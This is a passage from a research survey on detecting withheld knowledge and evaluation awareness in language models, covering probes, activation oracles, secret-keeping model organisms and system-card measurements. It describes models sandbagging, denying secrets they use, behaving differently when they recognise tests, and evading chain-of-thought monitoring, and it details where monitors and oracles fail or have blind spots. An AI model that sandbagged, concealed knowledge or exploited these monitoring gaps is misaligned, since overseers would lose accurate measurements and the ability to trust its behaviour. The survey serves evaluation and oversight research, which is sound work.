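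To test an extraction method, researchers need independent grounds for saying that a model knows something. Hollinsworth and colleagues accept any one of three grounds. The conversation may contain clear evidence, such as a tool's result. The model may state the fact once the researcher removes whatever pressure led it to say the opposite. Or the model may have done well on training data that it could have predicted only by learning the fact. An evaluator who suspects sandbagging can often use only the third, because they do not know what is causing the model to hold back and so cannot remove it.

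### Knowing a fact and carrying out a task

Suppose a biology test asks which of four temperatures suits a step in a laboratory procedure. A model picks the wrong one, but an evaluator finds the right one in the model's activations. The model encodes this fact but might still be unable to carry out the procedure, which also requires ordering the steps, responding to results and detecting its own mistakes. Small error rates also compound over a long task. A model that gets each of 20 independent steps right 95% of the time gets all 20 right only about 36% of the time.

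A model can also have a capability without its activations containing a fact that anyone could read. For example, if a model solves long problems by writing out its reasoning, its activations may contain no trace of the final answer before it starts writing.

The value of latent knowledge to an evaluator depends on the test. A multiple-choice exam measures knowledge directly. If a model answers 40 of 100 questions correctly and its activations carry the right answer to another 35, it may know the answers to 75. On a security challenge, an evaluator might find that the model had recognised the vulnerable line of code before it failed. This would rule out one reason for the failure but would not show whether the model could write a working attack.

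### Looking for truth without labels

An ordinary probe needs examples labelled with correct answers, and evaluators may lack these for questions that no person can answer reliably. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) proposed a probe that needs no labels. It uses the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true.

The researcher takes a yes-or-no question and makes two texts from it, x⁺ with the answer "yes" and x⁻ with the answer "no". The researcher records the model's activations on each text, then subtracts the average activation of all the "yes" texts from each of them, and does the same for the "no" texts. This stops the probe from simply detecting which word is present. The probe turns each activation into a probability p that the text is true, using the same formula as logistic regression. Training adjusts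 the probe to minimise the average, over all questions, of

[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))².

The left-hand term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. If it were the only term, the probe could make it zero by giving every text a probability of 0.5. The right-hand term discourages this because it is small only if at least one of the two probabilities is close to zero.

| p(x⁺) | p(x⁻) | Consistency term | Confidence term | Total |
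|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.64 | 0.01 | 0.65 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |

To answer a question, the researcher averages p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻). The total training loss would be the same if the probe labelled every true text false and every false text true, so the researcher must still work out whether a high average means true or false.

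Burns and colleagues found that the probe was about 4 percentage points more accurate, on average, than the answers the models gave when asked directly. It also stayed accurate when a prompt led a model to give wrong answers. These were ordinary models that had not been trained to hide knowledge, so a small gap between a probe's accuracy and a model's in a capability evaluation does not show that the model is withholding anything.

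Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery*, showed that properties other than truth can also satisfy the formula. Let h be any property that a question either has (h = 1) or lacks (h = 0), such as being more than ten words long. If a probe has p(x⁺) = h and p(x⁻) = 1 − h, its two probabilities always add up to 1 and one of them is always zero, so both terms of the formula are zero. This probe minimises the formula, but its answer to every question is h. In practice, the method finds whichever suitable property stands out most in the activations. When the researchers added a distraction to the texts, such as the stated opinion of a fictional character, the probe often learned the distraction.

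This objection matters for sandbagging because a model that imitates a weaker one may represent the answer the weaker model would give. That answer is also "yes" or "no" but never both, so it fits the formula as well as the truth does. An evaluator who runs the method on such a model could recover the false answers the model was already giving.

### Models that are wrong in a marked context

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) built test cases in which a model's answers contradict its knowledge. They fine-tuned models to answer correctly when the name Alice appeared in the prompt and to make systematic errors when the name Bob appeared. They then trained probes on the Alice prompts and applied them to the Bob prompts.

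The probes usually tracked the true answer rather than Bob's, especially in the middle layers. The best probe, a logistic regression on pairs of opposite answers, recovered 89% of the gap in AUROC between the truthful and untruthful contexts, and 75% when the questions were also harder than those used to train it. The test on harder questions is closer to what an evaluator needs, since an evaluator might train a probe on easy questions, which people can label with confidence, and hope that it works on questions they cannot label.

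Alice serves the same purpose as the password in a password-locked model, and like reference-grafting, the method needs a context in which the model answers honestly. A quirky model must also compute the right answer in Bob's context for a probe to find it there. A model that has learned to copy a weaker model's mistakes might never compute it.

### How an activation oracle works

A probe can detect only what it was trained to detect. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained language models to answer any plain-language question about another model's activations. The oracle is a copy of the model under study with a small set of added weights, which are the only weights trained.

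To use an oracle, the researcher gives the target model a prompt and records its activations at one layer, usually halfway through the model. These are K vectors, v₁ to v_K, one for each chosen token. The researcher then writes a separate prompt for the oracle with the layer number, K question marks as placeholders, and a question such as "What is the secret word?"

The oracle begins to process this prompt like any other text. After its second layer, the software changes the oracle's own activation h_i at each placeholder to

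h_i + ‖h_i‖ · v_i / ‖v_i‖,

where ‖h_i‖ is the length of the vector h_i. Dividing v_i by its length leaves only its direction, and multiplying by ‖h_i‖ gives it the same length as the oracle's own activation. The added vector is therefore never too faint to matter or so large that it swamps the rest. The oracle then processes the altered activations through its remaining layers and writes an answer. Activation steering uses the same kind of addition, but here the target model runs unaltered and the vector serves as input to the oracle.

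An untrained copy of the model makes little sense of such input. Karvonen and colleagues trained the added weights on about a million examples of three kinds:

- questions about the system prompt behind a conversation, such as what tone the assistant should take
- yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a film review is positive or a statement is true
- requests to predict up to 20 tokens that came just before or after the recorded ones

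The prediction task needs no labels, so researchers can produce as much of this data as they like. Training an oracle for an 8-billion-parameter model takes only about 10 hours on one H100 chip. None of the training examples used activations from a fine-tuned model, so an oracle that finds a secret planted by fine-tuning is doing something it was not directly trained to do.

### Models that keep a secret

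In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) built three kinds of model that use a piece of information but deny having it.

| Model | What it hides | How it got the secret | What the auditor must guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taboo | A word that it gives hints about | Fine-tuning on 300 conversations in which the word never appears | The word, in one guess |
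| User Gender | Whether the user is a man or a woman | Fine-tuning on 500 questions whose best answer depends on it | One of two options |
| Secret Side Constraint | An extra instruction, such as to reply in Polish | The instruction is in the prompt, in an encoding called Base64 | The instruction, in five guesses |

They checked that each model used its secret. For User Gender, for example, they asked questions whose right answer depended on the user's gender. The models did nearly as well as an ordinary model that had the secret in its prompt. The auditor was a small language model that received a conversation and the output of one extraction method.

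The white-box methods included a sparse autoencoder and the logit lens. A language model normally turns only its last layer's activations into word probabilities. The logit lens applies the same step to a middle layer, and the most probable words sometimes reveal a concept that the final answer leaves out. Both methods helped the auditor on ordinary conversations. Cywiński and colleagues also took the same readings from the original model, which had no secret. Those readings either did not help the auditor or made it perform worse. The Base64 model was the exception, because the original model could already decode some of the instructions.

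The most successful methods were black-box. One starts the model's reply with words such as "My secret is:" and lets it continue. Another has the model write the user's next message, which works because the model was trained to keep the secret only when writing as the assistant. These methods succeeded more than 90% of the time on User Gender and Secret Side Constraint. The white-box methods also helped when the prompts asked for the secret directly, but less than the black-box methods did. Neither kind was effective on Taboo, though the replies improved when the researchers combined the black-box methods with a request for the word in another language. Adding noise to the activations helped little in any of the three settings.

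Cywiński and colleagues explain the weaker white-box results by noting that a model can refuse a direct question without retrieving its secret, which leaves no trace of the secret in the activations to read. The same could happen in a capability evaluation if a model gives a stock wrong answer without working out the right one. An evaluator would do better to record activations while the model is doing a task that requires the knowledge.

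Karvonen and colleagues ran their oracle on the same three kinds of model. It named the Taboo word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier white-box method, and identified the encoded instruction 59% of the time, compared with 52%. It matched or beat the best black-box method on two of the three kinds of model. It was also simpler to use, because it needed one prompt, while the earlier methods used up to four hand-tuned stages.

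Both sets of experiments used models with a single planted secret, and planting a secret can make it too easy to find. In an earlier draft, Cywiński and colleagues fine-tuned the Taboo and User Gender models without any unrelated conversations. The models' activations were then biased towards the secret all the time, which made white-box methods look unrealistically good. For the final versions, they trained on ten times as much unrelated chat as secret-related data. A secret that a model acquired over a long and varied training process might be even harder to read.

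Karvonen and colleagues also tried to measure how much of a model's knowledge the oracle misses. They taught models six facts about each of 100 fictional people, such as Maria Silva's favourite food, then recorded activations on a prompt that gave only the person's name. The oracles for three open-weight models named the right fact about 14% of the time, and the oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 did 35% of the time. Yet the open-weight models answered more than 80% of such questions correctly when asked openly. Some of this difference may come from the models themselves, because their accuracy fell almost to chance when the questions were yes-or-no. Even so, an oracle's failure to name a fact does not show that the model lacks that knowledge.

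### Answers that do not come from the model's thinking

An oracle can answer correctly without detecting any knowledge that the target model has not stated. The activations at a token contain much information about the surrounding text, and more than half of the oracle's training consists of recovering that text. The oracle can therefore reconstruct the target model's input or output and use it to give an answer that an evaluator could have obtained from the transcript. This problem is called text inversion.

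*Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* tests publicly released oracles for Qwen3 models on three tasks in which the nearby text does not contain the answer:

- The target model read an arithmetic problem, and the oracle had to give the result before the model had written any of it. The oracle produced the same few numbers whatever the problem was.
- The target model had changed its answer to please the user and then written reasoning to justify it that never mentioned the user. The oracle could not reliably tell this reasoning from the ordinary kind.
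- The target model was working on a logic puzzle with a missing piece of information. The oracle could not identify what was confusing it.

The oracles were at or near chance on all three. The arithmetic task is the closest to what a capability evaluator would want, since the oracles must give an answer that the model has not yet given. However, the answer may not have been in the activations for the oracles to find, because a model may work out a sum only as it writes the answer.

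The oracles did better on tasks that resembled their training. They could detect that a researcher was subtly steering the target model before the steering affected its text, and they could choose between several plausible reasons why a model had changed its mind. But when the researchers edited the text to find the source of these correct choices, they found that the oracle was mostly repeating nearby keywords.

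Many of the oracles' answers were too vague to check, and the oracles made up details when pressed for them. *current activation oracles are hard to use*, a longer account of the work, describes a target model that was counting the ways to arrange plates around a table. The oracle mentioned arrangements of letters, which involve related mathematics, but then discussed the letters in the word "BANANA", which had nothing to do with the problem.

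Better training may fix some of this. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) criticises the questions about system prompts and the token prediction in the usual training data. It recommends better conversations, text that the target model wrote, a stronger injected signal, and activations from several layers at once. According to the paper, the largest gains will probably come from a new unsupervised training task, which nobody has yet found.

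### Oracles that fail to report what they have seen

Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, found that when an oracle has trouble with a fine-tuned model, training it on that model's activations can make the problem worse. They fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B to hide one of five words, such as "leaf" or "moon", then trained a separate oracle on each copy and compared these oracles with one trained on the original model. The table gives results for models that hinted at their word and whose fine-tuning included no other data.

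| Oracle's training activations came from | Named the exact word | Gave the word or a close associate |
|---|---|---|
| The original model, with no secret | 94% | 99% |
| A model hiding a different word | 71% | 86% |
| A model hiding the same word | 35% | 51% |

The loss was specific to the word. The "leaf" oracle gave a low probability to "leaf" but could still find "moon", even in a model that was hiding both. The "moon" oracle did the reverse. For models that refused to discuss their secret, all the oracles did worse and the differences between them were smaller.

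A linear probe on these oracles' own activations could still identify the hidden word well above chance. The word's probability then fell steadily in the later layers, but it rose again when Bersia and Gaintseva removed the fine-tuning from layers 18 to 23.

They do not identify the exact computation responsible, but the training suggests a reason. Every activation the "leaf" oracle was trained on carried a trace of "leaf", but none of the training questions asked about it. The oracle could have answered those questions just as well while ignoring the trace, and repeatedly mentioning leaves would have made its answers worse.

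An evaluator can avoid the problem by using an oracle trained on the model before it learned to hide anything. This is possible when the suspect behaviour comes from a late fine-tuning run and the developer has kept the earlier version. If a model learned to sandbag during its main training, every available activation might contain traces of that training, and the oracle could have the same blind spot as the "leaf" oracle without the evaluator knowing. The evidence so far comes from one small model and five words, so nobody knows how common such blind spots are.

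### Oracles and sandbagging

Agarwal and Agarwal (2026) tested oracles on sandbagging, and report in their title that oracles detect it when it is induced by a prompt but not when it is instilled by fine-tuning. Similarly, the AI Security Institute's deception probes worked well on prompted models and poorly on some fine-tuned ones. Text inversion could produce this split in the oracle results, because an oracle that merely recovered text from the context would find a prompted model's instruction to fail, while a fine-tuned sandbagger has no such instruction in its context.

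According to Soopal and colleagues, Agarwal and Agarwal found a weak signal on their fine-tuned sandbagger. They could not tell whether it came from the sandbagging or from the fine-tuning, because they had no honest model with matching fine-tuning for comparison.

Soopal and colleagues built such models for their own study of probes and found that even this control has limits. They trained a probe to distinguish a sandbagging model from a harmless one fine-tuned on the same questions with correct answers. Within one training run, it separated the two perfectly. They then repeated the training with different random seeds and tested whether a probe trained on four pairs of models worked on the fifth. They had decided in advance to require an AUROC of at least 0.9 with no more than 10% false positives. The probe met this standard on one of the five pairs, or two after they added other kinds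 of harmless fine-tuning to its training data. No one has reported the same test for oracles, but they too could pass on one matched pair and fail on another.

### Telling a reading from a guess

An oracle is itself a capable language model, so it can answer some questions from what it already knows. In an example from *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, researchers asked oracles about topics that Chinese models censor. The answers came mainly from the oracles' own knowledge and revealed little about the target model. Each way an oracle can be right for the wrong reason needs a different control.

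| Possible source of a right answer | Control |
|---|---|
| The oracle's own knowledge | Ask the same question without any activations |
| The text around the activations | Give the transcript to a language model that sees no activations |
| The target model before it acquired the secret | Use activations from the original model |
| A side effect of fine-tuning | Use activations from an honest model with matching fine-tuning |
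| A preference for the option named last | Ask again with the options in the opposite order |

The paper recommends making the test without activations standard. Suppose a model fails 100 questions and an oracle reads the right answer to 60 of them from the model's activations, but still gets 55 right without the activations. The activations add only 5 correct answers, so the evaluator has little evidence that the model knew the other 55 when it was tested. Reversing the order of the options is another simple check, which *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) uses when asking an oracle whether a model believes it is being evaluated.

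The oracle's own knowledge is also informative in a capability evaluation, because the oracle is a fine-tuned copy of the model under study. If the oracle answers a hazardous biology question without being given any activations, the original model's weights probably contain the answer, and training the oracle has brought it out. But this recovers the knowledge by fine-tuning, which an evaluator could attempt more directly with the methods described earlier.

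None of these controls would reveal a blind spot, which makes an oracle miss an answer instead of inventing one. An evaluator could look for blind spots by planting a known secret in a copy of the suspect model and checking whether the oracle finds it. Bersia and Gaintseva's results suggest that this check could miss some blind spots, because their oracles could read other words but not the one that mattered.

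Evaluators also need to know how much to trust a particular answer. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that their oracle often answers when it has little basis to, because it was not trained to express doubt. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) compares five ways to measure an oracle's confidence. The study tested four oracles on models that each hid one of 20 words, and the oracles' free-text answers were right between 17% and 65% of the time.

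Asking the oracle to rate its confidence from 0 to 100 gave no useful signal. In two examples from a model that was hiding the word "blue", the oracle rated its confidence at 100 for both a right answer and a wrong one. Asking the same question 20 times with some randomness worked better. The right answer came up in 75% of attempts in the first example, while the most common answer in the second came up in only 10%.

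The best method was to give the oracle the list of 20 words and compare the probabilities it assigned to each. On one oracle, this more than doubled the accuracy of free-text answers, because common words such as "secret" were no longer possible answers. Multiple-choice exams also supply a list of options, so an evaluator could use this method there.

These measures show how strongly the oracle favours an answer, but not whether the answer came from the target model's activations. In the secret-word tests, an oracle that always favoured the same word could be right for only one model in 20. But on an exam, an oracle with knowledge of the subject could confidently choose the right option every time without reading the target model, so the evaluator would still need to run the test without activations.

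The choice of layer also has a large effect. For one 27-billion-parameter model, Torrielli and colleagues' oracle was right 41% of the time when given activations from three-quarters of the way through the model and 6% of the time when given activations from halfway. They could pick the better layer because they knew the secret words. An evaluator who does not know the answers would have to choose the layer using planted secrets and hope that the withheld knowledge is readable at the same layer.

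## Detecting whether a model represents a task as a test

Evaluators can also search a model's activations for signs that it has recognised a test. If it has, its score may not show how it would perform elsewhere. This recognition, called evaluation awareness, is verbalised when the model mentions the test in its reasoning or reply, and unverbalised when only its internals suggest it. Developers usually count the verbalised kind by having a second language model search transcripts for statements such as "this may be a test".

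### What a count of statements misses

*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* cites a comparison of two of Anthropic's Claude models by the UK AI Security Institute. When asked after an interaction whether it had been an evaluation, Claude Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of evaluations and the newer Opus 4.6 identified 45.5%. But the rate of unprompted mentions of being evaluated fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. Someone who counted only those mentions would have concluded that the newer model was less aware of being evaluated.

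Counting a model's statements that a task is a test gives a lower bound on how often it recognises tests, but only if the judge is strict. A judge that flags ambiguous remarks could overestimate the rate.

Asking the model afterwards does not reveal how often it was aware of being tested during the task, because the question itself raises the possibility of a test. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan et al., 2026) describes a model's ability to identify tests when prompted as probably closer to an upper bound on that awareness. On that view, Opus 4.6's rate of awareness in the institute's tests was probably between 2.3% and 45.5%, which is too wide a range to be of much use.

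### Whether awareness changes the score

Recognising a test affects a score only if the model then behaves differently, and the score can move in either direction. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a study by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen, which OpenAI cites. They compared how six models behaved in a test of whether they respect warnings with how the same models behaved in similar situations from anonymised records of real use. The models wrote that they were being evaluated in 57.0% to 83.7% of the test runs, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of the real cases. All six behaved worse in the test than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points.

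The models' guesses about what the test measured seem to have mattered more than whether they noticed it was a test. They succeeded in 61.3% of runs where they correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, but in 22.8% of runs where they guessed it was about resisting malicious instructions. Hsu and Arnesen caution that they matched test and real cases only approximately and that six models is a small sample. A confusing scenario could also have caused both the wrong guess and the failure. The study concerns conduct, but a model could also lose marks on a capability test by misjudging what the grader wanted.

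Other results suggest that the effect varies between models. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* cites work by Knecht and colleagues in which adding or removing written awareness had at most a small effect on the answers of open-weight reasoning models. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) used an environment designed to tempt models into cheating, and added a line to the start of the prompt saying that the environment was part of a benchmark. With the added line, the share of runs in which Claude Fable 5.2 took a shortcut fell from 34% to 7%, while the share for the earlier Fable 5.1 fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the result very tentative because the work took only a couple of days.

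A model may score lower on tasks it recognises as tests because it is holding back, or because the tasks that look most like tests are harder. Suppose a model appears to recognise 80 of 100 tasks as tests and solves 24 of those 80 (30%), but solves 16 of the other 20 (80%). These scores fit both explanations. To find out whether recognition lowered the score, an evaluator would have to change the model's awareness of being tested while keeping the tasks the same.

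### Six open-weight models

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) examined whether internal and written signs of awareness agree in six models from the Qwen, Olmo, Gemma and Nemotron families. The models had 7 to 49 billion parameters.

The probe uses 16 pairs of prompts from earlier work by Hua and colleagues. Both prompts in a pair set the same task, but one includes wording such as "You are talking to a real user" and the other "You are talking to an AI evaluator". At each layer, the probe's direction is the difference between the mean last-token activations for the two kinds of prompt.

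The researchers then applied the probe to prompts from other sources. Each test set contained 100 real conversations from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, and 100 prompts from MASK, an honesty benchmark. They repeated the test with ten different samples. A separate calibration set contained 200 chats and 200 questions from GSM8K, which tests school mathematics, and TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions.

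The probe separated benchmark prompts from chats with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer of every model, but the result depended heavily on the layer. At several layers, especially in the Olmo models, the AUROC was below 0.5, so the probe tended to rank the prompts the wrong way round. In the Nemotron model, the AUROC was about 0.8 in the earliest layers and close to chance in later layers.

The models rarely wrote anything about being tested. Heidari and colleagues collected three answers to each of 1,000 MASK prompts. GPT-5.4 scored each answer from 0 (no awareness) to 3 (strategic adaptation to the test) and was told to choose the lower score when in doubt. Depending on the model, between 93.9% and 99.8% of answers scored 0. Almost all the others scored 1, for weak or ambiguous signs of awareness.

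The rank correlation between the probe's score and the judge's score on individual prompts was also weak, staying below 0.19 in every model and layer. This is partly because the statements are rare. If 5% of answers show signs of awareness and the rest are tied at zero, even a probe that ranked that 5% above everything else would reach a correlation of only about 0.38. But rarity doesn't fully explain the weak correlation, because in four of the six models the probe did no better than a random direction.

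The models may recognise tests without writing about them, or the probe may detect some other difference between benchmark prompts and chats. Heidari and colleagues found that adding the direction to a model's activations could make it write about being tested. The average judge score rose by at most about 1.5 points in Qwen3-8B, 0.7 in Olmo3-7B and 0.2 in Olmo3-32B. The direction can therefore affect what the models write, but a direction built from the difference between "evaluator" and "user" might have this effect even if the model does not normally use it to recognise tests.

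The researchers also tested versions of the Olmo models from different stages of training. The base models, which had learned only to predict text, already separated the two kinds of prompt. Fine-tuning on example responses made the separation clearer, and later stages had little further effect. A base model might distinguish exam questions from chats as types of text without representing itself as the one taking the exam.

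### Labels based on the source of a prompt

Benchmark prompts and real chats differ in topic, style and length, so a probe can tell them apart without detecting evaluation awareness. Heidari and colleagues acknowledge these differences but think they are unlikely to dominate the probe's direction, because the 16 training pairs keep the content fixed and change only the words about evaluation. The test data still contain these differences, though, and a direction learned from the training pairs may overlap with the model's representation of, say, formal writing. If the benchmark prompts are more formal than the chats, that overlap could raise the AUROC.

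The source of a prompt is also a poor label for what a model recognised. Some WildChat users try to get around the model's safeguards, much as a tester would, and a model may treat a benchmark question as an ordinary request. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* distinguishes recognising an exam-style question from suspecting that someone intends to evaluate the model. An ordinary Qwen3.5-27B model expressed this suspicion on 9.5% of WildChat prompts, more often than on any of the four capability benchmarks in the study. If the labels came from the dataset, a detector that correctly flagged those chats would be marked wrong.

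Researchers can train a probe on transcripts in which the model writes that it is being tested. This labels each prompt, but only for verbalised awareness. Capability evaluators most need to find cases in which the model represents the task as a test but doesn't write that it is one, and a probe trained on written statements may not detect them.

### A model organism that marks its awareness

In the November 2026 study, researchers tried to provide the missing label by training Qwen3.5-27B to put the section sign, §, in its reply whenever it recognises an evaluation, without mentioning this in its reasoning. They could then test whether a detector built without information about the sign could predict it from the model's activations.

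The model was first fine-tuned on 164,470 synthetic documents about a fictional company, Guild AI, whose X100 models add the sign whenever they believe they are being evaluated. The model learned to do the same, but it also produced long reasoning about whether it was in an evaluation and whether to use the sign.

The researchers then removed this reasoning from the model's behaviour. They collected its responses to benchmark questions and WildChat prompts, had another language model edit out any discussion of tests or the sign, and trained the model to prefer the edited versions. They kept only the benchmark responses that contained the sign and the WildChat responses that did not, so the model might have learned to associate the sign with the format of a benchmark question.

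To test for this, the researchers varied the system prompt. The table shows how often the sign appeared when the prompt said only that the model was an X100, and when it also said that the interaction was or was not an evaluation.

| Prompts | X100 only | Told it is an evaluation | Told it is not |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 99.7% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 63.2% | 83.3% | 0.9% |
| IFEval, a test of following instructions | 2.8% | 51.4% | 0.0% |
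| HarmBench, a set of harmful requests | 5.0% | 94.3% | 0.0% |
| WildChat | 14.8% | 62.1% | 0.2% |

The sign almost disappeared when the model was told that the MMLU questions were not an evaluation, which suggests that the sign depends on the idea of an evaluation and not only on the format of the questions. Telling the model that it was in deployment had much less effect, leaving the rate on MMLU at 98.3%. The researchers note that these results do not necessarily conflict, since a deployed model can also be evaluated.

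The sign seems to track recognition of exam-style questions. It tended to appear on prompts where the original model had written about answering a test question, with a rank correlation of 0.42. Its correlation with suspicion about the user's intent was −0.09. Exam-style cues are common in capability tests, but the organism is less useful for studying tests where a model uses tools. On two such benchmarks, the sign appeared in only 6.3% and 0.4% of responses, even when the researchers told the model it was being evaluated.

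The training reduced written test awareness but did not eliminate it. The organism still wrote about answering a test question on up to 20% of prompts in the capability benchmarks, compared with close to 0% elsewhere.

The researchers tested ten linear probes, an activation oracle and the Jacobian Lens, which resembles the logit lens but uses an averaged estimate of how the remaining layers would transform an activation. They compared the probabilities the Jacobian Lens gave to words associated with evaluation with those it gave to words associated with deployment. They built all the detectors from the original model, so none could have learned what the sign meant, and they read activations only from before the sign appeared.

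The most informative position was just before the model began its reasoning. The table gives the AUROCs at that position for the best version of each method and for a probe by Hua and colleagues. EvalAwareBench and Triggers are sets of prompts for studying evaluation awareness.

| Prompts | Best probe | Jacobian Lens | Activation oracle | Probe by Hua and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat | 0.794 | 0.821 | 0.562 | 0.477 |
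| BIG-Bench Hard | 0.850 | 0.777 | 0.716 | 0.931 |
| EvalAwareBench | 0.512 | 0.657 | 0.702 | 0.494 |
| Triggers | 0.527 | 0.516 | 0.517 | 0.443 |
| Median | 0.661 | 0.717 | 0.632 | 0.485 |

No method worked on all four sets. The results also somewhat overstate performance, because the researchers chose the best versions after comparing many probes, readouts and positions. The oracle did only slightly better than an untrained copy of the model, whose best readout had a median of 0.580.

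The high scores on BIG-Bench Hard could come from a detector responding to the first word of each prompt. The prompts began with either "Answer" or "Make", and this difference alone predicted the sign with an AUROC of 0.973.

The last column is especially relevant to the six-model study because Heidari and colleagues took their 16 prompt pairs from the same earlier work. Their probe could separate benchmark prompts from chats. Here, a probe from that earlier work was tested on predicting the organism's behaviour within a single dataset, so differences between datasets could not help, and it was close to chance on three of the four datasets. The models differ, so the comparison is not direct, but the result suggests that some of the success in the six-model study came from recognising the type of prompt. As in that study, steering along the probe's direction could change behaviour that the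 probe did not predict well. Steering one way raised the rate of the sign on WildChat from 14.8% to 37.5%, and steering the other way lowered it to 0.9%.

The poor results may be only partly due to the detectors themselves. Fine-tuning could have changed the model's activations enough to make detectors built from the original model less accurate. The sign might also be partly a learned response to the form of a question, in which case the output of a detector of real awareness would sometimes differ from it. The study used one organism and one training method, so it cannot show how much either factor matters.

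In other respects, the model organism's recognition of a test should have been easy to detect. It responded to obvious cues, and preparing to show in its output what it had recognised probably left traces in its activations. A model that noticed a test but gave no sign of it in its output could be harder to detect.

### Readings from developers' own models

Developers can apply these methods to their own models before release, and Anthropic has published some results in its system cards, the reports that accompany new models. Most of these results come from tests of the models' conduct, so they do not show how often the models recognise capability tests.

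Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 reports a test of whether four features related to awareness predicted the model's behaviour. Anthropic sampled ten responses to each of 100 "honeypot" prompts, which are invented scenarios that give a model an opportunity to misbehave. It used an earlier version of Sonnet 4.5 because the final version produced too few responses without verbalised awareness for a reliable analysis.

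The features modestly distinguished responses that mentioned a test from those that did not. But the analysis included the responses, so the features might only have been activated by words about testing. When Anthropic used the prompts alone, the relationship was weaker. Among responses that did not mention a test, the features predicted misbehaviour slightly better than chance. Anthropic concludes that the features account for a small but non-zero part of the variation in awareness statements and behaviour.

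For Claude Mythos Preview in 2026, Anthropic used an activation verbaliser, a copy of the model trained to describe an activation in words. The verbaliser learns to write descriptions from which a second copy can reconstruct the activation. This training rewards descriptions that help with reconstruction, but does not directly reward true ones.

Anthropic ran the verbaliser on transcripts from automated audits, in which one AI model tests another in simulated situations. It first removed transcripts whose scenario or system prompt mentioned evaluation or monitoring. It then recorded activations at the colon that introduces each of the tested model's turns, where the model often stores information about its coming reply. A language model checked the verbaliser's descriptions for signs of awareness of being tested, such as "This appears to be a simulated AI safety evaluation". It found awareness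 in 7.6% of turns, mostly without the tested model mentioning it in its output, and ambiguous signs in another 9.4%.

The rate is much higher when Anthropic counts whole conversations, because one turn is enough for a conversation to count. Anthropic found no unverbalised awareness in 71.3% of conversations, leaving 28.7% with some. *Evaluation Awareness*, an online summary of the card, similarly gives about 29% of transcripts. If 7% of turns showed awareness independently, about 30% of five-turn conversations would contain at least one such turn. An audit can include several conversations, and more than half of full audits contained some awareness, though Anthropic says this may partly reflect "debrief" conversations that discuss evaluation openly.

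As a control, Anthropic applied the verbaliser to 465 internal transcripts from its coding tool, Claude Code. Its output indicated awareness of being tested in only seven of about 2,700 turns (0.3%), so it does not give this reading indiscriminately. But ordinary coding sessions differ from the audits, which include scenarios such as a user trying to buy enriched uranium. Anthropic acknowledges that false readings might be more common in high-stakes deployments.

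Text inversion may be a problem here, as it may be for activation oracles. The verbaliser might recover the uranium scenario and label it a test even if Mythos Preview had not represented it as one. Anthropic built a linear probe as a second measure, but it was noisy and agreed only weakly with the verbaliser. In some transcripts, both measures showed clear signs that the model was aware of being tested, which made Anthropic more confident about those cases.

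Some scenarios produced especially high rates of unverbalised awareness, including those in which the model faced shutdown. Anthropic saw no obvious difference between the model's alignment scores on these scenarios and on others. Because this compared different scenarios, it does not rule out an effect of awareness on the scores.

Later system cards continue to report substantial awareness of being tested. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 verbalised this awareness significantly more than earlier models did. It also reports that Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 show this awareness and reason about being graded, at rates it describes as "significant, and not always verbalized".

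For Claude Mythos 5.2, released by November 2026, Anthropic tried to measure whether awareness of being tested had shaped the model's choices. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that an investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each audit transcript, and a judge scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 2 to 5 meant that the evidence was weak or that the awareness was unconnected to anything the model did. A score of 6 or more meant that readings from the interpretability tools linked the awareness to a specific choice. Mythos 5.2 scored at least 6 on 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

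These figures are not comparable with the 28.7% for Mythos Preview, because they exclude cases in which a model was aware of being tested but did not seem to act on that awareness. They also depend on a judge's view of why the model made a choice. cheema criticises Anthropic for saying little or nothing about how, or how much, awareness changed the model's behaviour. Without that information, a reader cannot tell whether the test results were too good or too bad.

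According to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI reports more signs of awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI also found that the newer model was better at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests, which would make a count of written statements less reliable. One set of biology scores fell slightly, and thezvi worries that awareness and sandbagging may have contributed. The fall alone is not evidence of either, because small changes in a score can have many causes.

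### Asking the model to pick out the test

Evaluators can also measure how easily a model tells their tests from real use without reading its activations. Ahlqvist and colleagues show a model two transcripts, one from an audit and one from real use, and ask it which is more realistic. Their "realism win rate" is the share of comparisons in which the model chooses the audit. If the model could not tell the two apart, the rate would be about 50%.

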